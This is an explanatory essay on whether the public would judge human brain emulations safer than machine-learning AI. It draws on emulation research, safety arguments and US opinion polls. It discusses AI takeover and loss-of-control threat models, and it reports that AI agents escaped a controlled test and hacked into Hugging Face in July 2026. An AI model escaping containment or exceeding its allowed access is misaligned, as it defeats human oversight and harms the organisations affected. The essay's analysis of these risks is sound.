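# Would the public regard fast, copyable human emulations as safer than machine-learning AI?

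## What is a human emulation, and why do some researchers think it safer than AI?

A human emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Neuroscientists usually say "whole brain emulation", and most surveys use "mind uploading" for the act of making one. No human emulation exists yet. Some researchers think emulations would be a safer form of advanced digital intelligence than the systems that companies now train, and a few would hold those systems back until emulations are ready. Whole societies would have to wait under such a plan, so it matters whether ordinary people would also think emulations safer or would see an emulation as one more digital intelligence beyond anyone's control.

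*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches the outputs by whatever means is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

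The diary model is a small example of machine-learning AI, whose abilities come from training on data rather than from copying a brain. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples or score well. Developers do not choose the resulting dispositions one by one, and they have trouble identifying them from the numbers afterwards. An emulation would start with the dispositions of a person whom other people have met.

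### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Researchers record neurons' activity while the animal or person is alive, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up under a microscope. They scan the brain to map its wiring only after death, because scanning destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another). It shows little of the chemistry that sets how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is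 a billion terabytes).

Modellers turn the map into equations. A simple model neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks some of the total away and fires when the rest crosses a threshold. More detailed models track the separate ion channels in the cell membrane. Model synapses can have a fixed strength, but they must change with use if the emulation is to learn. Modellers then adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches recordings from the living brain. Where no recordings exist, they have to infer those quantities from anatomy, which leaves many of them uncertain. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation can leave out.

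Running the model takes a computer and some kind of body, real or virtual. The body sends sights and sounds to the model's sensory neurons and moves when its motor neurons fire. Memory is a tighter limit than calculating speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single top graphics chip already computes fast enough to emulate a mouse brain, but the emulation needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip holds at most 288 gigabytes. Once a human emulation was running, its owners could copy it and speed it up, which nobody can do with a person. Copying means running several instances of the same emulation at once. Speedup is how many times faster than a biological brain the emulation runs, so a speedup of 1,000 would give it 1,000 years of thinking time in one calendar year.

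### How far the science has come

Brain emulation has reached the fruit fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the wiring diagram of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. They kept every parameter value from an earlier published model and connected the network to a simulated body. Odours set the firing of the smell neurons, and the firing of the leg motor neurons moved the legs. Across nine virtual arenas, the simulated fly walked round obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. This fell to 18% when the team shuffled each neuron's partners while keeping the number and sign of its connections, and to 2% when they replayed the unshuffled network's leg commands with the senses switched off. The wiring itself therefore accounts for a good deal of the behaviour.

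The failures in the same paper matter just as much for human emulation. Of 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, seven fully met the criteria the team wrote down beforehand. The neuron that triggers escape could not drive the take-off muscle's neuron until the team manually added an electrical junction missing from the wiring diagram. An odour also activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the team had to scale down one class of synapse to bring the figure into range. An emulated person's conscience may well need similar manual adjustment, and it will be harder to tell when that adjustment is right.

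Mammals are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, people have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Costs are falling, though. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with human checking alone costing billions of dollars, and describes a newer approach that would take about five years and $100 million. Its author now thinks a human brain could be running on a computer within a few decades. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* still describes modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain as out of reach.

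Company announcements about brain emulation need careful reading. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covers Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that joined a fly brain model to a virtual body and plans a mouse brain within two years. The article adds that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. Some "digital brains" are also a different kind of model from emulations. Stanford scientists intend to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A model that learns to predict brain data may match a brain's responses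 without reproducing what causes them, and the safety case for emulations depends on those causes.

### The case for thinking emulations safer

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that any powerful digital intelligence with goals is dangerous because it rearranges the world to suit them, and most large-scale rearrangements would kill humans. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most or all intellectual tasks.) Values differ widely even between animal species, and the range of values an artificial system might have is far larger. The case for emulations is that they would start with human values. An emulation of a kind person would care about other people from the outset, without anyone having to work out how to program kindness.

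Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with two other routes to human-level AI: AI built from the ground up, which includes machine-learning AI, and "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's. Eth ranks emulation as the safest and neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous, and explains the ranking by two effects of similarity to a human brain. As systems become more brain-like, they become messier and so harder to align with the values a designer picks. But human values such as compassion come built in only when the likeness is very close. As similarity increases, expected safety therefore follows a J-shaped curve, first falling and then climbing steeply, so AI that only partly resembles a brain is expected to be less safe than AI built from the ground up.

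Part of Eth's argument is dated. He asks how anyone could specify fairness or happiness for a machine, but developers now rely heavily on human text and feedback to teach their systems how to behave. Eth foresaw that method and thought emulations would help with it by supplying feedback faster than biological people can. The remaining worry is whether a system that has learned to describe human values also acts on them when it matters. An accurate emulation would not raise that question in the same form.

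Another reason to think emulations safer is that their abilities would be familiar. Eth remarks that the world already holds seven billion minds of human-level intelligence and that none has managed to take it over, so one more should not either. An AI built from the ground up might arrive far more capable than the cleverest human. It might also improve itself quickly, while the brain's tangled design would slow down anyone trying to improve an emulation, leaving time to stop a bad one. This argument is persuasive for a single emulation at ordinary speed, but much less so for emulations that can be copied and sped up. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that copying and speedup together could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers, unlike any human who has lived.

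Some researchers also point to people's long practice in judging one another. Eth argues that psychology and psychiatry offer ways to detect antisocial tendencies in an emulation, and that nothing comparable exists for an AI with no human original. Salamon adds that testers could restart an emulation from the same saved state and test it repeatedly, which is impossible with a living human. Because an emulation's psychology would be roughly familiar, they could also design many of the safeguards before the technology arrived.

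Neither author treats emulations as an endpoint. Emulated researchers could also design AI, and do it faster, so Salamon calls a world of emulations unstable and asks only whether it would make a good outcome more likely. She thinks it probably would, largely because emulations could run faster than human brains. The United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. A project with a similar lead, running emulations at 1,000 times human speed, would have 4,000 years of thinking time for safety work before its rival caught up. Faster computers would also speed up the emulations, so they would keep pace with the AI programs they were testing.

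By Eth's account, Nick Bostrom agrees in *Superintelligence* (2014) that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three routes, but leans towards building AI from the ground up before emulations. He argues that ground-up AI will eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity will have to survive its arrival whatever happens earlier, and putting emulations first would add a dangerous transition without removing one. Eth replies that the later transition would be safer if fast, capable and well-chosen emulations managed it.

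The dispute is over whether developing emulations before advanced AI would lower the total risk of catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, *b* the chance when advanced AI arrives in a world that has emulations, and *c* the chance when it arrives in a world without them. Developing emulations first is safer only if *a* + (1 − *a*)*b* is less than *c*. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but if *a* were 5% and *c* were 20%, emulations would have to bring the risk from AI below about 16% to offset their own risk.

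### Objections and replies

Emulations may not keep the motives they inherit. Salamon herself warns that once people start editing emulated brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast". An authority could keep resetting an emulation to a moment when its loyalties suited the authority, and competition could gradually eliminate unprofitable traits. Eth replies that emulations would not want to become the kind of agents they now dislike, and would edit themselves cautiously. That is plausible if emulations make the decisions, but less reassuring in the economy Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. Eth concedes that market forces there would select and adjust emulations for profit, and might override any preference for ethical ones.

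*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation named Emma. Her makers start from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, so at first she has hardly any coherent beliefs or desires. They then tune her for the equivalent of millions of years of biological thought, deceiving her, erasing her memory and inducing fear until the unwanted thoughts stop. Because Emma is not a copy of any one person, she inherits no one's character, and her makers have to align her much as they would any other AI. Emma is a thought experiment, but the gaps in the fly model suggest why real engineers might end up doing something similar. They would have to fill in whatever a scan fails to capture, and each addition would weaken the claim that the emulation's motives came from a person.

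Another worry is that research on emulation could lead to brain-like AI instead, the worst point on Eth's J-curve. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon grants that all three also speed up brain-like AI. If a project stalled close to an emulation, people with no interest in copying anyone faithfully could use its methods. Eth proposes selectively funding nanoscale probes that record living synapses at work, because he expects emulation to need them and brain-like AI not to. He admits that the probes would also speed up brain-like AI relative to AI designed from scratch. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who wrote the field's 2008 roadmap, thought emulation was possible without such probes, which would greatly weaken Eth's argument if they are right.

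So far, AI's contributions to neuroscience are better documented than neuroscience's contributions to AI. Zanichelli and colleagues credit AI tracing software, along with faster microscopes, with cutting the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. A crude freeze on AI could therefore slow emulation as well. This does not refute the worry about spillover, which concerns what happens when emulation research gets close to succeeding.

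Human motives include cruelty, greed and the wish to dominate. When Salamon told her audience that emulations have our values, she showed a picture of marching soldiers. Eth accepts that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded, though he expects public debate over the first candidates to favour people of better than average character. Defenders can fairly say that human vice is at least a known danger with known warning signs. Screening candidates for those signs is a real advantage over machine-learning AI, but probably a smaller one than it sounds, because the signs come from people who live at ordinary speed among equals. No psychiatrist has examined anyone running a thousand times faster than normal, let alone a coordinated group of that person's copies.

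### Pausing AI until emulations arrive

The proposal for a pause builds on the safety case by holding back advanced AI until emulations are ready. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, considers ways to make humans capable of managing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and finds problems with most of them. It argues that genetic enhancement is too slow, and that brain implants good enough to help would also be good enough to build the superintelligence. Emulation seems most likely to work, it argues, provided that everyone holds off building superintelligence for the extra time emulation needs. Combined with Salamon and Eth's arguments, the plan would have governments cap AI below some level of capability while researchers finish the scanning and modelling. The first emulations would then use their speedup to work out how to build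 stronger AI safely.

Some people who want emulations don't want a pause in AI development. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) presents uploads as a way for people to keep up with superintelligence as it arrives, with their values and memories intact. The Asimov Press essayist took up emulation largely out of concern about AI risk, but has since grown less sure that it will help because AI is moving so fast. A pause is meant to remove that doubt by giving emulation research more time.

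If human emulation is decades away, a pause on stronger AI would have to last for decades, through many elections and many chances for some government or company to break it. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban stronger AI after a run of disasters in the 2030s, and scientists come to regard emulation as the most promising path to AGI only by 2080. For much of their lives, voters would be giving up whatever stronger AI might have brought them, and no government could keep the pause going for long without their consent.

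In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. The quoted sentence makes no exception for a superintelligence that began as a person, so a heavily sped-up emulation might also need public approval. People would in effect have to agree to go without stronger AI and also to accept emulations in its place, and they could well do the first but not the second.

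Bradley and Saad tell a story in which the public raises little objection to emulations and regards warnings about unsafe ones as fringe opinion. Some people in the story take comfort in humanity's mostly non-catastrophic record of aligning human brains with human values. This reasoning is close to a popular version of the safety case made by researchers who think emulations safer than AI, but a fictional public's reaction isn't evidence of how real people would answer.

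Three questions are easily confused. The first is whether emulations are safer than machine-learning AI, which depends on engineering and human nature. The arguments of Salamon, Eth and Bostrom address only this question. The second is whether people think emulations are safer. This is a question of perceived safety, meaning how safe people believe others would be if the technology existed, and answering it requires surveys and experiments. The third is one of moral approval, meaning whether people judge it right or wrong to make emulations. Someone might trust an emulated neighbour far more than any trained machine and still think it wrong to make her. Similarly, Bradley and Saad condemn what Emma's makers do to her, even though it largely succeeds in aligning her.

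## Has anyone asked the public to compare emulations with AI?

No known survey or experiment has asked the public whether emulations would be safer than machine-learning AI. The few academics who study public attitudes to mind uploading have asked about uploading on its own. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, by Thornton, Lang and colleagues, uses it as an example of a future neurotechnology and calls the public an understudied audience for such technologies. Thornton's *Mind uploading* reports an online survey, mainly in the UK, on how aware people were of the idea and what they thought of it. Such research can show whether people like uploading, but not whether they would prefer it to stronger AI.

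The nearest evidence comes from AIMS, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. In 2023 its researchers asked the same group of Americans about mind uploading and about banning various kinds of AI, but did not ask them to compare the two. Most people with an opinion opposed uploading, and somewhat larger majorities supported the bans. The questions differ too much to infer from these results that the public minds emulations less than AI, and some of the differences could reverse that conclusion.

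### The 2023 survey

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds, has run AIMS since 2021. The main survey is mostly about the moral standing of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as happiness and suffering. Between May and July 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute added a one-off supplement on AI risk, safety and regulation, which included the two questions on uploading.

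Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) recruited 1,099 US adults through commercial survey panels for the supplement reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. They weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The sample was already close to the census, so weighting reduced precision only slightly, and the sampling error on a typical percentage is about three points either way. People who join survey panels may still differ from other people in ways the census does not record.

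One question about uploading asked whether respondents agreed with a plain statement of support for people one day using advanced technology to "upload their minds into computers". Of those with an opinion, 41.2% agreed. The Sentience Institute reports the remaining 59% as opposed to mind uploading.

The other question gave arguments before asking for a view. The arguments in favour were that uploaded humans could use fewer resources, live longer without biological disease, become more intelligent and do more to improve the world. The arguments against were that people would no longer be truly human, that uploading would change who we are and how we want to live, and that it would distract us from improving the real world. Respondents then answered on a sliding scale from 1 (oppose) to 7 (support). Excluding those who chose exactly 4, the neutral point, 39.3% supported uploading. The results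 of the two questions are within two points of each other, so the majority against uploading probably doesn't depend on how either question was designed.

Neither version mentions copying, speedup, the risks of other kinds of AI, or the possibility that an upload might harm someone else. The arguments against uploading are about identity and distraction. A person who finds uploading unnatural and a person who fears an uploaded dictator would both count as opponents. The answers therefore measure support for a practice, which is closer to moral approval than to perceived safety. They also don't measure willingness to upload, because both questions are about humans in general, and a respondent could support other people's freedom to upload even if she would never do it herself.

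### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table sets the uploading results beside the supplement's results on bans and on a pause in AI development.

| What respondents judged | Result | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Humans uploading their minds, plain statement | 59% opposed | People with an opinion |
| Humans uploading their minds, with arguments on both sides | 61% opposed | People not at the neutral point |
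| Ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% supported | People with an opinion |
| Global ban on data centres big enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% supported | People with an opinion |
| Global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs | 70% supported | People with an opinion |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% supported | People with an opinion |
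| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% supported | People with an opinion |
| Six-month pause on some AI development, after a warning about risks | 69% supported | All respondents |
| Six-month pause on some AI development, after a claim about benefits | 66% supported | All respondents |

People can oppose a practice without wanting to ban it, as many do with gambling. Some of the 59% presumably feel the same way about uploading. If so, support for a ban on uploading would have been lower than 59%, and the gap between uploading and AI would be wider than it looks.

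A second difference works the other way. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and the supplement allows a rough estimate of how much. When the statement supported government regulation to slow AI down, 71% agreed. When it opposed the same regulation, 37% agreed, which leaves 63% on the side of regulation. Support was therefore eight points higher when measured by agreement than when measured by disagreement. The researchers measured support for bans by agreement, but opposition to uploading, in the plain version, by disagreement. Adding eight points to the 59% who opposed uploading would bring the figure to 67%, above the 63% who would ban smarter-than-human AI.

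That correction is probably too large, since opposition was 61% on the sliding scale, which had no statement to agree with. Even so, a four-point gap between uploading and smarter-than-human AI is too small to rely on given this kind of doubt, even before allowing for sampling error.

The percentages for the bans and the plain uploading statement also leave people out, because Pauketat and colleagues counted agreement only among respondents who gave an opinion. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion on uploading, for example, the 59% opposed would be 47% of everyone. The Sentience Institute's summary describes the result as "over half of Americans", which is more than the calculation supports. People may well have skipped the uploading question more often than the questions on AI, because the subject is obscure. The Conversation's *How uploading our minds to a computer might become possible*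 describes hardly any public awareness that academics are debating it. The pause percentages include everybody, so 69% support for a pause almost certainly represents more people than 70% support for a ban on sentient AI.

The bans can be compared more fairly with one another, since respondents were asked whether they agreed with each one and the answers were counted the same way. The results give little support to the idea that a human element reassures people. Bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids drew 71% and 72% agreement, compared with 63% for a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, even though only the first two were described as global bans.

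It is less clear what respondents had in mind, because the researchers left both terms undefined. The Sentience Institute presumes that people were picturing futuristic cyborgs rather than hearing aids, and notes that uploads might count as either AI-enhanced humans or human-AI hybrids. It suggests several possible reasons for the support, including a general fear of all advanced AI, prejudice against minds not made of flesh, and a feeling that mixing humans with AI contaminates the human part. Only the first of these is about danger, so a person with either of the others could think a hybrid safe and still want it banned. An emulation, unlike a hybrid, has no living body to contaminate, and it is hard to guess whether people would find that better or worse.

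### How many people would accept the whole plan?

A plan to hold AI back until emulations are ready needs supporters who both want AI restricted and accept emulation. The published percentages only very loosely limit how many such people there are. If the same respondents had answered both questions, and 63% would ban smarter-than-human AI while 41% support uploading, at least 4% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 104%, and at most 41% can.

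The institute has published the individual answers, so anyone could narrow this down by counting the people who gave both responses. That count would be a better guide to the politics of waiting for emulations than any of the separate totals, but it wouldn't show that those people think emulations are safer. Someone might support a ban on AI out of fear and support uploading in the hope of living longer, without connecting the two.

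### A survey that counted emulations as AI

Pauketat and colleagues also told AIMS respondents that an emulation is a kind of AI before asking what they thought about AI. A comparison would need to leave that classification open. At the start of the supplement, and again on the relevant pages, they defined "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, now or in the future, with or without a physical body. Their three examples were robots, problem-solving computer programs and "virtual copies of human brains".

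Counting emulations as robots/AIs is reasonable in a survey of attitudes to digital minds, but it is a serious limitation when the question is whether people would see emulations as a separate and safer category. If a respondent says that robots/AIs may harm future generations, her answer formally includes emulations, but nobody can tell whether she was thinking of them.

The results suggest that many people were not thinking of emulations when they answered questions about robots/AIs. Taken literally, a global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs would forbid any emulation able to feel happiness or pain, which is presumably what most people who want to be uploaded hope to become. Yet 70% supported that ban and only 59% opposed uploading. Unless very different people gave opinions on the two questions, a fair number must have supported the ban without opposing uploading. They may have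 believed that uploads would feel nothing, but more likely they had forgotten the definition after several pages of questions about robots and pictured a robot.

People can distinguish emulations from other AI when a question names emulations specifically. In the main 2023 survey, respondents expressed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for any of ten other kinds of AI. Nobody seems to have asked respondents to rate the same list for danger.

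A related problem is that the ban on artificial general intelligence does not specify whether a sped-up emulation would count. The researchers deliberately left "artificial general intelligence" undefined to find out how people responded to the term without guidance. Respondents' forecasts suggest that they understood it loosely. Their median guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two years and human-level AI in five, although researchers normally expect a general intelligence to be at least roughly human-level. Someone who thinks of artificial general intelligence as a better chatbot, due in 2025, is supporting a different ban from the one a safety researcher has in mind.

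### How firm are these answers?

Changing the surrounding questions may have changed the answers by several percentage points. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 61.5% in the main 2023 survey, which emphasized the moral treatment of sentient AI, and 69.5% in the supplement, which emphasized risk and safety. With more than a thousand people in each survey, chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap. The change of emphasis is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two surveys, so some other difference between the samples may have contributed.

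*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning sentient AI also rose eight points in the main survey over three years, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. A change of surroundings can apparently shift this answer as much as the arrival of ChatGPT and the events that followed.

The supplement's emphasis on danger matters for uploading because both uploading questions came from it. In their results, Pauketat and colleagues group these questions with those on science fiction, which respondents reached only after the sections on AI risk. If the uploading questions came at the same point, people judged uploading after many reminders that AI might be harmful. A survey about dementia or life extension might have found the public more welcoming, but nobody has run one alongside AIMS to check.

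Arguments inside a question seem to have had less effect. The supplement included two questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One, taken from the polling company YouGov, mentioned the open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for the pause, and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The other gave the critics' reply that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits. Support for a pause was 69.1% after the warning and still 65.9% after the reply. Both figures cover all respondents, so the same people seem to have answered both questions, and a wish to be consistent could have kept the gap small.

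Adding arguments also made little difference to support for uploading, which was 41% without them and 39% with them, although the change from a statement to a sliding scale could have masked a small effect. These results don't show that people's minds are made up, because each side's argument was only one sentence long and the arguments left out the inherited motives on which researchers rest their case for emulations. Support for a six-month pause is also weak evidence of support for one lasting decades.

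Survey results also depend on where the sample comes from. In November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults recruited in the usual way and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for much of the research on digital minds. Although they used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the usual sample and 57% on Prolific. The Prolific group perceived less risk from AI and felt less moral concern for it.

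Reweighting the Prolific answers would not have fixed this. The Prolific group was more liberal, less religious and more experienced with AI, but the researchers calculated that characteristics like these explained under 8% of the difference in caution about sentient AI. The rest came from something they had not measured. A quick online experiment comparing emulations with AI could easily have the same problem. Randomly assigning participants to read about one or the other would make the results more reliable, since an unusual sample distorts the overall level of worry more than the difference between two groups drawn from it. Even that difference could mislead if people who already know AI well react unusually to the idea of an emulation.

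Later surveys do not appear to have updated the uploading figures. The 2024 comparison is about sentient AI, and no uploading result from that year seems to have been published. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, reports that the institute ran another wave of AIMS and a new supplement in 2025, but gives no findings on uploading from either. The 59% therefore still comes from one survey in mid-2023, when ChatGPT had been available for less than nine months.

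## What do people fear about AI, and would emulations escape those fears?

Pollsters have asked about AI far more often, and much more recently, than about uploading. Their surveys from 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them American, show what people fear about AI and how common each fear is. The questions about those fears did not mention emulations, so we can only infer whether emulations would escape them.

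### How worried people are

Americans grew warier of AI around the time ChatGPT appeared and have stayed that way. Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Only 9% were more excited. But among adults under 30, the "more concerned" share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern fell among people aged 50 to 64.

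Most people think AI could cause a catastrophe, but about a third or fewer see a serious probability of one. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The figures are much lower when pollsters ask how likely this is. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of people in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post saw a high risk of human extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026)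 reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

Even people who expect AI to cause extinction seldom treat it as a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The poll ran in late May and early June 2026, before the summer's most alarming news.

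### Did the break-in of summer 2026 change minds?

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first. The episode closely resembled what many people had already told pollsters they feared, so a jump in fear in later polls would not have been surprising.

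Questions that the same pollster asked before and after are the best test, and answers to the broadest ones changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control, about the same as in August 2025. A similar share of adults, 61%, said in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*.

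Reuters/Ipsos did find a small rise on another question. In September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the pollster first asked in March. With 1,277 respondents, chance alone could produce a three-point change. The break-in was already public by August, so the comparison misses the first reaction. There was also other AI news by the September poll. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed the story of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

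In several polls, most respondents said AI was developing too fast. Fox News found that 59% of voters thought so in January, according to *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026). The share was 63% in February, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and 71% in May (YouGov, 2026). In late September, after the break-in, it was 64% in a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The differences are probably due more to the answers each poll offered than to events. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave Pew a view, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, a larger share than AP-NORC found in September.

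Opinion has moved more on narrower questions. *對AI疑慮升高？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the share of voters opposed to the US government using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. The latest poll included 3,526 registered voters, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the polls were fourteen months apart, and a conflict with Iran in between could have changed how people think about military AI. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that opposition to new data centres nearby grew from 65% in March to 72% in September in Quinnipiac's polling. Much of that opposition concerns electricity prices and jobs, and would apply equally to a data centre running emulations.

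Overall opinion can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). People seem to take some of their view of AI from their party, and they might do the same with emulations once politicians took sides.

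YouGov, by contrast, titled its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The fairest reading of this poll and the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos results is that the break-in may have increased worry about particular uses of AI, but did not create the general fear or add much to it.

### Slowing AI without stopping it

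Most Americans want AI development to at least slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. In late September, Quinnipiac gave 1,202 adults four options. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down for the same reason. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Reuters/Ipsos found less support that month when it asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad. Fifty-five percent said good, 13% said bad, and nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer.

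These questions concern AI development in general. A September 2023 YouGov poll came closer to asking about a ban on superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of the 1,118 respondents said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, the think tank that commissioned the poll, was not a neutral party, but AIMS found similar support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI the same year.

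Public support for waiting for emulations depends as much on what people think a pause is for as on how many want one. Quinnipiac's respondents were choosing a pause that would last until someone could evaluate AI's safety, whereas waiting until researchers can emulate a human brain could take decades. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted AI stopped altogether. Most thought the United States had to develop it to stay competitive, and faster than China. Many also hoped for medical discoveries. The 30% who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll are the most likely to support a long pause, but even they may have been thinking of months.

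### Which fears would emulations remove?

The table lists the main fears about AI. To judge whether emulations would escape them, we suppose that emulations did the work people now expect of advanced AI. The middle columns are based on data, while the last column is entirely inference.

| Fear | Poll result | Reported by | If emulations took AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets out of control and endangers humanity | 62% of voters say it could | CNA | Smaller if people fear alien goals; much the same if they fear any mind too capable to stop |
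| People use AI to harm others | 52% worry about this more than about autonomous agents | Quinnipiac University Poll | Remains |
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% see a high risk | The Pulse of NH | Remains |
| AI leaves fewer jobs | 71% expect this within 20 years | McClain and Park | Remains, and may grow |
| AI widens economic inequality | 54% see a high risk | The Pulse of NH | Remains unless many people share ownership |
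| People can no longer decide things without AI | 62% see a high risk | The Pulse of NH | Remains |

Of the fears people have about AI, emulations are most likely to ease the fear of losing control. Someone who fears a machine with goals that no human ever had could be reassured by a mind that began as a known person. But "out of control" can describe an AI that has the wrong goals or one that nobody can switch off, whatever its goals, and the polls don't distinguish between the two. Emulations would address the first worry far better than the second.

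Some evidence suggests that alien goals are not the first thing people fear about AI. Civiqs polled more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, and two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. *Public Perceptions of AI* (Civiqs, 2025) reports that the main reasons people gave in their own words were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is subject to too little control and regulation. An emulation might be more accurate, since a person can usually tell when she doesn't know something, but it would do nothing about bad actors or weak regulation. Civiqs ran this poll before the Hugging Face break-in, and people asked today might mention machines acting on their own more often.

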